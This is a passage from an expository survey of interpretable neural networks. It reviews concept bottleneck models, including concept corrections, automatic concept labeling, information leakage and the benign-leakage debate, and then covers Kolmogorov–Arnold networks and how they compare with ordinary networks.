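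A linear head adds a second limitation. In another of their tests, the label was 1 if exactly one of two concepts was present. No weighted sum of the two can express this rule, for the same reason that an additive model cannot represent the product of two features.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector. For concept i, the network computes one vector c⁺ for the case that the concept is present and another, c⁻, for the case that it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and the head receives the mixture

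p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

If the concept "white wings" has p = 0.1, c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (−1, 0), the head receives (−0.7, 0.1). If a user then says the wings are white, p becomes 1 and the head receives (2, 1). To prepare the head for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced a random quarter of the probabilities with the true values during training.

Concept embedding models were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than models with one number per concept. On the celebrity photographs, they were also more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested bottlenecks with extra unnamed units, a form of side channel. These were similarly accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect on the predictions, unlike in concept embedding models.

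However, the explanation is still the list of probabilities, while the head receives the vectors. The two-concept test shows that this list can leave out information the head uses. If each vector depended only on its own concept, a linear head would add two separate contributions and fail. For the head to succeed, at least one vector must carry information about the other concept.

### Corrections that update related concepts

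In the grebe example, correcting the value for ear tufts left the value for the long white neck at 0.7. A birdwatcher would infer that a grebe without tufts is more likely to have a long white neck, but a standard bottleneck model treats its concepts as independent given the photograph. A user may therefore have to correct several related concepts one by one.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler for which the model has missed that the main color is yellow. Correcting this should also make a yellow crown more likely. Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over all the logits, including how each pair varies together. When a correction moves one logit, the expected value of another moves by

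(covariance of the two ÷ variance of the corrected one) × shift of the corrected one.

Suppose the logit is −1 for a yellow main color (a probability of 27 percent) and −0.5 for a yellow crown (38 percent), with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Vandenhirtz and colleagues limit the shift to a 99 percent confidence region, which for a single concept means 2.58 standard deviations. The main color's logit rises by 2.58, so the crown's logit rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06. This brings the crown's logit to 1.56, a probability of 83 percent. The head receives a definite "yes" for the main color and samples from the updated distribution for the other concepts.

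Before any corrections, this model identified bird species correctly 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for a bottleneck model that passes on only "yes" or "no" and 69.6 percent for a concept embedding model. The first few corrections raised its accuracy much faster than that of the other models, especially when the user corrected the most uncertain concepts first. An earlier design, which predicts each concept from the ones before it in a fixed order, also captures dependencies between concepts but took 15 times as long to make predictions. The concept embedding models in this comparison responded poorly to corrections, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues had trained them without the random corrections that their inventors recommend.

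Not every probabilistic version spreads a correction from one concept to others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that the probabilistic concept bottleneck models of Kim and colleagues (2023) represent each concept's vector with a normal distribution but do not model dependencies between concepts. Correcting a concept in these models should therefore have about the same effect as in an ordinary concept embedding model.

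The joint normal distribution requires much more computation as the list of concepts grows. For every photograph, the network must output 6,328 variances and covariances for 112 concepts, and almost 400,000 for 892 concepts. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, also objects that the update is not exact, because it starts from a single chosen logit rather than from the concept being present. Park instead assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden classes with typical combinations of concepts, and that the concepts are independent within a class.

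A correction then changes only the class weights, by Bayes' rule. Suppose a photograph has a 40 percent chance of belonging to a "yellow bird" class and a 60 percent chance of belonging to another class. The main color and the crown are each yellow with probability 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. The chance of a yellow crown is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 percent. If a user confirms that the main color is yellow, the weight of the first class rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06) = 86 percent, and the chance of a yellow crown rises to 79 percent.

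Park reports 72.4 percent accuracy on birds, compared with 69.9 percent for the stochastic model. Park also reports the most effective interventions on all four datasets tested. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the normal distribution to unnamed variables, so correcting a named concept also updates them.

All these updates rely on correlations in the training data. If a user correctly states that the main color of a black-crowned yellow bird is yellow, the update would push the value for crown color in the wrong direction, and the user would have to correct that too.

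### Bottlenecks without a fully labeled dataset

Labeling each of 112 concepts in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgments. Most datasets have no such labels, and researchers have tried several ways to do without them.

One way to build a concept bottleneck model is to start from an already trained network. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method that converts one layer of such a network into a bottleneck, using a small subset of examples with concept labels. Another method, according to Vandenhirtz and colleagues, uses a bank of concept directions, which are patterns in the network's representation that separate examples with a concept from examples without it. The result is a self-interpretable network despite the name "post-hoc", because its predictions go through the concepts. But a concept is easy to recover only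 if the original network already represents it clearly. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, reading bird concepts from a finished network gave almost three times as many errors as training a network to predict them from the start.

Other methods replace the human labelers with foundation models. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the usual procedure. A language model such as ChatGPT lists properties that would help to identify each class. A vision-language model, trained on both images and text, then judges how well each property fits each training photograph. The main designs differ in the second step:

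- Label-free concept bottleneck models use CLIP, which turns both the photograph and a phrase such as "red eye" into vectors. The similarity of the two vectors serves as the concept's value, and an encoder learns to reproduce these values.
- LaBo (short for Language in a Bottle) passes the CLIP similarities directly to a linear head. It needs no encoder of its own but has to run CLIP for every new photograph.
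- VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a model that searches a photograph for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it. The encoder learns from the resulting yes-or-no labels.

Park points out that someone correcting a concept in a label-free model has to choose a replacement number for it, because a CLIP similarity is a continuous score rather than a yes-or-no value.

### How good are automatic labels?

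Debole and colleagues compared automatic labels with expert ones on three datasets: the birds, photographs of celebrities' faces, and computer-generated images of simple colored shapes. They gave every model the experts' list of concepts, so only the labels differed. Precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of concepts actually present that the model finds. The table gives both, averaged over concepts. (LLaVA is a vision-language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each concept.)

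| Source of labels | Birds | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Labels for the shapes were the worst, although the colors are easy to name. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial images are too unlike the models' training data. They used a small version of LLaVA and expect larger models to label better but need more computation.

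Models with inaccurate concepts can still predict well. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, measured how often a concept's value is higher for a random image with the concept than for one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect concepts give 1. On birds, the label-free model's concepts scored 0.45, no better than guessing, while those of a model trained on expert labels scored 0.97. Yet their F1 scores for predicting the species were close, at 0.67 and 0.69. On shapes, the label-free model reached an F1 score of 0.96 with a concept score of 0.72. The 2025 paper had reported much lower concept scores for apparently the same models, such as 0.31 for the label-free model on shapes, so the exact values are uncertain. In both papers, however, the model trained on all the expert labels had more accurate concepts than any model that relied on automatic labels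 alone.

The developers of these designs had reported higher accuracy on birds, but with vocabularies of up to ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list carries more information about the label, even if the concepts are meaningless. The prototype network that recognized birds by their similarity to car parts worked similarly. A label-free model can therefore list "red eye" among its reasons when the unit with that name does not track red eyes.

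### A few hundred expert labels

Debole and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called VH-CBM. Experts label concepts in only 340 images. An existing vision model, CLIP or DINO, turns every image into a vector, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates each concept in a new image from the labeled images with the most similar vectors. The Gaussian process also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which helps decide which concepts the experts should label next. A linear head then learns to predict classes from the estimated concepts, using all the training images.

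| Dataset | Share of training images with expert labels | Best automatic labels | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | All expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The last four columns give F1 scores for the concepts. VH-CBM beat the automatic labels on every dataset and came close to or slightly exceeded full expert labeling on two of the four. Its probabilities were also much more reliable, so a user can better judge which concepts to check.

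Much of the gain may come from the vision models rather than the Gaussian process. With DINO vectors, linear probes trained on the same share of labeled images matched or beat the Gaussian process on faces and skin lesions. In practice, a few hundred expert labels improve the concepts considerably, whichever method spreads them to the other images.

### Selecting fewer concepts

Thousands of automatically proposed concepts are also too many for a person to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start from a large pool of unnamed concepts and keep only the ones a task needs. The pool comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's representation from a few active units at a time. An opaque classifier serves as the teacher, and the method adds concepts one by one:

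1. It fits the teacher's scores with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far and finds the images with the largest errors.
2. In those images, it looks for regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck, and lists the concepts active there.
3. It adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining error, retrains the head and repeats the process until further concepts no longer help.

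A final round of training randomly cuts off the end of the list, so the head learns to predict from the first few concepts alone. The model passed 90 percent confidence with two concepts on an easy photograph of a gorilla, but needed 14 to reach 95 percent on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

On five of six image datasets, the method used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear model on the full pool. Its accuracy was close to or better than the teacher's on all six, but the skin lesion dataset still required hundreds of concepts. On news articles, it reached 90.4 percent accuracy with about 94 concepts, matching a linear model that used 31,477.

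The last step is to name the concepts. An automated agent can propose a name by editing images and checking when the concept's unit responds, and with a few dozen concepts a person can review every proposal. Stammer and colleagues leave verifying these names to future work. They also point out that the method selects concepts for their agreement with the teacher, whether or not they are good reasons for a prediction. If the teacher recognizes grebes by the water around them, the bottleneck will probably include a concept for water, though a reviewer is more likely to notice it in a list of 30 concepts than in one of 30,000.

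## Does a concept unit carry only the concept it is named after?

A concept unit usually carries more information than the concept it is named after. Standard training rewards the unit for predicting its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. This leakage often makes a model more accurate but its explanation less faithful. A unit can also detect its concept from the wrong part of the image, and removing leakage does not fix this. Researchers can now measure both problems, but they disagree about whether all leakage must be removed.

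### Two birds with wings

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell sparrows from finches using a single concept, "has wings". The unit outputs 0.62 for every sparrow and 0.68 for every finch. Both values are above 0.5, so the explanation for either bird is "has wings: yes", and the concept accuracy is 100 percent. The head, however, can compute

score(finch) − score(sparrow) = 100 × wings − 65,

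which gives −3 for a sparrow and +3 for a finch. The model is then about 95 percent sure of the right species each time, on the strength of decimals that have nothing to do with wings. If a user confirms that a sparrow has wings by setting the unit to 1, the difference jumps to 35, and the model becomes certain that the sparrow is a finch.

Joint training, which minimizes label loss + λ · concept loss, encourages such a code. For a concept that is present, the concept loss is −log of the unit's value. Lowering the sparrows' value from 0.68 to 0.62 raises their concept loss from 0.39 to 0.48, an average of about 0.05 per image across both species if they are equally common. But the label loss falls from 0.69, the loss from guessing between two species, to 0.05. The code therefore reduces the total loss unless λ is above about 14. Values of 0.97 and 0.99 would add even less concept loss, and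 the head would only have to multiply the unit by 300 instead of 100.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show the effect in a small experiment with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if at least one of them is present. With λ = 1, the first unit's values also varied with the other concept and with the label. With λ = 0.01, their distribution was more like the label's than the concept's. Training the encoder before the head does not solve the problem, because the head can still learn to use extra information in the decimals. This cannot happen if the encoder and head are trained separately and the encoder passes on only "yes" or "no".

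### Measuring leakage in bits

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two early findings from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a unit, and found that units with high concept accuracy did not necessarily rely on the pixels that show the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that continuous concept values let the head use information about other concepts or about the label.

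Parisini and colleagues turned the idea into a score. For a unit with value ĉ, a true concept c and a label y, they compute

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the label. Since sparrows and finches all have wings, the true concept reveals 0 bits about the species. The unit reveals 1 bit, and the label contains 1 bit, so the score is 1, the maximum. A companion score compares pairs of units, to find out whether they reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

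Accuracy alone can miss leakage. On computer-generated images of 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that predicted every concept and label correctly. When they set all the concepts to their true values, one model did as well as a head trained on true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight experimental settings, the correlation between the label-leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes, so the score is useful as a warning but does not precisely predict the size of the shortfall.

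They also identified several causes of leakage. It increased when training gave the concepts little weight, and when units passed on logits instead of probabilities. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the true rule was non-linear, a linear head increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons, so a head chosen for readability can push the complicated part of the task into the units. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and with λ above about 10 the models often learned the label poorly.

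A label-leakage score near zero can mean that a model bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. A test by Park should catch this kind of bypass by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so any accuracy above chance must come from other information. In Park's tests, the latent class model showed no sign of leakage, but the label-free model, whose concept values come from CLIP similarities, leaked strongly.

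### Sufficient but not minimal units

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. A unit is *sufficient* for its concept if the concept can be predicted from it, and *minimal* if it contains no other information. Standard training requires only sufficiency, so a unit that encoded the entire photograph would still satisfy the objective.

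Their remedy adds a third term to the loss:

label loss + β · concept loss + γ · Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the value of unit j and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit. In the example, 0.62 and 0.68 correspond to logits of 0.49 and 0.75. With that much noise, even the best head could tell sparrows from finches only about 55 percent of the time. The encoder could move the two values further apart, but at least one of them would then be far from 3 and incur the penalty. Corrections become simpler too, since a user's "yes" always means 3.

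Almudévar and colleagues tested for extra information in the units by leaving some known properties off the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the units removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of their bottleneck.

| Images | Outside information, ordinary | Outside information, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal |
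|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The top two rows show that the ordinary model identified almost every object correctly, although the listed concepts support an accuracy of only about 25 percent. Its explanations would have listed accurate concepts for each object, while most of its success came from information beyond those concepts. The remedy removed much less of this extra information on photographs, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult on varied images.

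Ordinary units also kept information that was useless for the task. For example, they reduced the uncertainty about the orientation of the simple shapes by 20.6 percent. So pressure from the label loss cannot be the only reason units carry extra information. Even the mildest version of the penalty removed all of this useless information. Models with a mild or medium penalty also responded best to corrections on birds and everyday photographs, whereas correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck sometimes increased the error.

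### Does the unit respond to the right part of the image?

A unit that outputs only "yes" or "no" can still rely on the wrong evidence. If grebes with long white necks always appear on open water, a unit named "long white neck" can detect the water instead of the neck. No leakage score would reveal this, because the unit's output would match the true concept exactly.

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested bottlenecks built from concept directions in an already trained bird classifier. They ranked the concepts in each prediction by value times weight and checked the top one against the dataset's labels. The top concept was present in only 55.4 percent of the correctly classified photographs. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, it was "white throat". Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a low value multiplied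 by a negative weight also gives a high rank, and the absence of a white throat is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

For the location test, Aysel and colleagues drew a heat map for each concept and marked the most active twelfth of the image. The center of the right body part fell inside this area 13.3 percent of the time for the top-ranked concept. When they marked half of the image, the figure was 59 percent. Randomly chosen pixels would score about 8 and 50 percent, so the maps did only slightly better than chance. The map for "grey leg" covered a whole nuthatch, and one for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg. However, they made these maps by enlarging a coarse grid from the end of the encoder, much as ProtoPNet does for its prototypes, and such maps can highlight the wrong part of the image. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the maps than against the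 units. Aysel and colleagues also expect bottlenecks trained on labels for each image to do better.

### Meaningless concepts with high accuracy

A model can classify well even when its concepts are unrelated to the images. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottleneck models that sorted photographs into 100 classes, using random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law as the concepts. Accuracy was still above 85 percent.

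A linear head can undo a linear concept layer. Suppose the encoder represents an image with two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the two "concepts" are the meaningless mixtures u = a₁ + a₂ and v = a₁ − a₂. The head can recover a₁ as (u + v)/2 and a₂ as (u − v)/2, then classify from those numbers as if the concepts weren't there. Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear layer between the image representation and the concepts, so that the two linear steps can't merge into one. This blocks the shortcut, but a head could still use information in the decimals of the concept values.

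Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a moderate number of random mixtures can be enough, because representations of real images tend to vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. In their experiments on photographs, named concepts did about as well as the same number of random mixtures. They therefore propose judging the concepts without the trained head, which can compensate for bad concepts.

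For this, they used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose shape, color and texture determine which of 36 classes the image belongs to. They replaced the trained head with one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. If the units represent the concepts they are named after, this head should classify the images correctly.

| How the concept units learned | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Correct-rule head |
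|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Automatic labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Automatic labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Automatic labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head hides all these failures. One cause of the failures is that the images used to teach the concept differ from the task images. For example, stripes in an abstract pattern may produce a different representation from stripes on a square. Developers can estimate this risk without concept labels for the task by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily the classifier separates them, the worse the concepts transfer. The correlation between this estimate and the actual error is above 0.9.

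The other cause is systematic error in automatic labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out during training, as the row with 25 percent errors shows. But if a labeler reports a boat whenever it finds water, the boat unit learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure this kind of error by correlating the label errors with the encoder's outputs. Grounding DINO did slightly better than CLIP and DINOv3 on this measure, although its units did worst with the correct-rule head. Its 85 percent concept accuracy is also misleading. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts in these images, and since most concepts are absent from any given object, units that mostly predict "absent" will usually be right. No single measure in this study is a reliable way to identify a good set of concepts.

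### Tying each concept to pictures

Another approach makes the meaning of a concept visible. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine concepts with prototypes. Their model predicts in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait, and masks everything else.
2. The model matches each part with the most similar of its learned prototypes.
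3. The part takes over the concepts listed for that prototype, such as "blond hair" and "bangs".
4. The head predicts the label from these concepts, which it receives only as "yes" or "no".

A table shows each prototype as a picture next to its concepts, so a person can check whether the picture shows the listed concepts. To keep hidden information out of the prototypes, the model converts each one into its picture and back into a vector before using it. Halfway through training, it also replaces each picture with the closest real image part.

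This reduced accuracy only slightly. On birds, the model identified 63.4 percent of the species, compared with 63.6 percent for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 64.5 percent for an opaque network. On celebrity portraits, its concept accuracy was 78.5 percent, compared with 81.3 percent. Colamonaco and colleagues also trained the model on colored digits with some wrong concept labels, so that a prototype might show one digit and list another. Correcting such entries in the table raised concept accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 percent, and deleting the faulty prototypes raised it from 92.9 to 96.9 percent.

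The masking ensures that pixels outside a part don't affect the concepts assigned to it. But for birds, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part, so the masking excludes no pixels in the dataset where location has been hardest to get right. An opaque encoder still determines which prototype is most similar, and such matches can look wrong to people, as they have with ProtoPNet. A larger set of prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people a longer table to check.

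### The defense of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate all leakage is a mistake. The argument's premise is that concept lists are almost always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every property a task will need. A photograph therefore contains information about the label that the listed concepts don't. With only 22 concepts, a bird model whose encoder and head were trained separately identified 47.6 percent of the species. Critics of leakage accept the premise that concept lists are almost always incomplete, and the results of Almudévar and colleagues on objects and shapes illustrate it well.

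An accurate model therefore needs some path for the missing information, but whether the accuracy is worth having depends on the use. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the tumor grade unit also encodes a prediction about spread, a doctor cannot check that prediction and may erase it by correcting the grade. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no further concepts are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based model.

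The defense is that leakage can be *benign* under two conditions. The representation must keep the label information that the concepts lack, and correcting a concept must replace everything the model uses about it. The wing unit doesn't meet both conditions, because correcting it overwrites the code for the species. A model could meet them with a wing unit that encodes only its named concept and a separate unnamed unit for the species. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the label error after all concepts are set to their true values.

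The model in the main demonstration uses the same 22 bird concepts plus 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3 percent of the species, about 26 percentage points more than the leak-free model, and its concepts were almost equally accurate. Corrections improved its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two heads. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the leak-free model. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.01.

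This evidence supports a side channel better than leaky concept units, since the extra information sits in units that aren't named after any concept. The overlap of the largest weights also doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together. Most of the additional 26 points presumably come from them, and the list of concepts does not explain that part. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the leak-free model explains no more while making many more mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leaked information may be a misleading shortcut, arguing that all deep networks have this problem.

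Successful corrections are weaker evidence when the concepts' own representations contain the extra information, as in concept embedding models, which are trained with simulated corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that, on a bird dataset and an artificial one, the vector for a concept's correct value (present or absent) revealed more about the label than the vector for the incorrect value. A correction can then improve the prediction because it substitutes a vector with more of this extra information about the label. They did not find this effect on three other datasets.

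### Correcting only some of the concepts

Users will rarely check all the concepts, so a model should also improve when they correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tests the defense of benign leakage on this point. It proves that partial corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even if one condition for benign leakage holds exactly and the other almost exactly.

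The conditions describe what the representation contains, but the harm comes from how the head uses it. Suppose the encoder tends to mistake reeds for ear tufts, and an unnamed unit also responds to reeds. The head may learn that tufts and reeds together indicate a western grebe. When a user correctly marks the tufts as absent, the head receives a combination that was rare in training, and its prediction may get worse.

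Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average label loss slightly. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. They then added a training penalty for every correction that increases the loss. This lowered the share of such orders to 51.4 percent and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. These increases are small, but they are averages over many photographs and could hide larger harm to individual predictions. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required.

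The two camps disagree less about design than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding an unnamed unit for the missing information, so that the named units can carry only their own concepts. Parisini and colleagues accept this idea in principle but warn that the model may come to rely on the unnamed unit so heavily that the concepts no longer matter. With a linear head, a developer can check this for each prediction by adding up the contributions of the unnamed units and showing the total next to the concepts. That would give readers the unexplained remainder that Madsen and colleagues' definition requires.

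## Can a network be read as an equation or a set of rules?

People can read some small networks as an equation or a set of rules if the inputs have names. A weighted sum of concepts is easy to check, but it cannot express a rule such as "exactly one of these two is present". Equation and rule networks can express more, in forms that a person can still write down, such as a physical formula, a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. Researchers have used them to recover known formulas, but networks for harder tasks often contain too many curves or rules to read.

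### Curves on the connections

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on every connection in place of a weight, and its units only add. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, introduced the current design. Unit j of the next layer computes

φ₁ⱼ(x₁) + φ₂ⱼ(x₂) + … + φₙⱼ(xₙ),

where every φ is a function of one variable. A single layer of this kind is an additive model. A second layer applies new curves to the sums, so the network can also represent the product x₁x₂, which no additive model can. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁² + x₂², and the output is

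½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁² + x₂²) = x₁x₂.

For the inputs 2 and 3, this gives 12.5 − 6.5 = 6. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply, its curves were straight lines and parabolas that followed this identity.

Each curve is mainly a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The network stores the spline as a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions, each covering a small part of the range, and training adjusts the weights. A cubic spline with five intervals has eight weights. Developers can add detail later by fitting a finer spline to the old one, without retraining from scratch.

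KANs are named after a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that two layers of one-variable functions, with 2n + 1 hidden units, can represent any continuous function of n variables on a bounded domain. The theorem supports KANs less than it seems to, because the functions it requires can be fractal and impossible to learn in practice. Liu and colleagues instead use smooth curves and any number of layers. They prove separately that if a function has an exact representation with sufficiently smooth curves, which not every function does, the error of cubic splines shrinks with the fourth power of the number of intervals.

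### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues illustrate the conversion with data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²) and a KAN with five hidden units:

1. Training includes a penalty on the average size of the curves and a second penalty that favors a few large curves over many small ones.
2. Pruning removes every unit whose largest incoming or outgoing curve is below a threshold. Here it removes four of the five hidden units and leaves three curves.
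3. For each remaining curve, a person or a program chooses a known function f, such as a sine, and fits the curve with c · f(ax + b) + d.
4. Further training adjusts only a, b, c and d.

The result was e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), the correct formula to two decimals.

A harder test, from knot theory, was to predict a knot's signature from its other properties. The signature is a whole number that helps mathematicians tell knots apart. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had already found a formula for it with the help of an ordinary network. The formula uses a length λ and the real and imaginary parts, μᵣ and μᵢ, of a complex number that describes the knot's geometry.

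| Source of the formula | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% |
| Smallest KAN | A sum of three terms | 62.6% |
| Larger KAN | Nested sines, tangents and exponentials | 84.0% |
| Larger KAN, fitted to a fraction | 4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | 82.8% |

The most accurate formula is the hardest to read. The last one resembles the mathematicians' formula, but only because Liu and colleagues assumed the answer was a fraction. In a broader search for relations between knot properties, KANs rediscovered known facts but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, found nothing new.

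KANs have been tested on finding the boundary between states in which electrons spread through a material and states in which they stay in one place. For one model of such a material, the true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. After rescaling, the KAN's formula was αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 plus four smaller terms in E and α, and it classified 99.0 percent of cases correctly. A physicist who didn't know the true boundary would have had no obvious reason to drop those four terms.

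### Accuracy and speed

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs fit several kinds of formulas more accurately than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, but usually took about ten times as long to train. On the knot data, a KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6 percent accuracy, compared with 78.0 percent for DeepMind's network with 300,000. Liu and colleagues later added that another laboratory had reached 80 percent with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, so the task does not require a large network.

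*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks, using equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of computation. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets and consistently better on images. On formulas, KANs did better in seven of eight comparisons with equal parameters, but the two were about even with equal computation. When Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks spline functions too, those networks matched or beat KANs on every formula. KANs' advantage on formulas therefore came from the splines and not from their position on the connections, so the main remaining argument for putting them there is readability.

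Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) came to similar conclusions in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical review that relies heavily on those experiments. They report that KANs run 1.36 to 100 times slower than ordinary networks and typically have about 11 times as many parameters in a layer of the same size. They attribute KANs' success on formulas to smoothness, since splines suit smooth functions better than the sharp edges in photographs.

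Later comparisons are more favorable to KANs, but the results depend heavily on the setup. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) found KANs more accurate than ordinary networks on 9 of 12 tabular datasets, with an average lead of 1.8 percentage points across all twelve. They tuned neither design, and on most datasets the KAN had about 16 times as many parameters, so its size may account for some of the lead. On a mushroom dataset, the KAN took 629 seconds to train and the ordinary network took 2 seconds.

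Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026), in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, trained more than a thousand networks to find the lowest-energy shapes of Skyrmions, stable lumps in a field that physicists use to model atomic nuclei. With default settings, KANs seemed far better than ordinary networks. Replacing the ordinary network's non-linear function with another common one closed more than four fifths of the gap. With tuned learning rates, KANs kept a tiny lead after the same number of training steps. In a separate test, the ordinary network was ahead with a 30-second limit, and there was no clear difference with a 120-second limit. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports that the ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate at predicting airflow, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.

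The slowdowns that Hou and colleagues report depend partly on software, so they are not a fixed property of KANs. In *PolyKAN*, Yu, Zhong and Huang (2025) wrote graphics-card code that trains one KAN variant 1.4 to 12 times faster than a baseline implementation. *Concurrent training methods for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025) describes a training method that took 2.3 seconds on a single processor thread, compared with 17.5 seconds for ordinary networks in MATLAB on a graphics card. In the same tests, a popular fast KAN package trained more slowly than the ordinary networks.

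### Accurate curves without a formula

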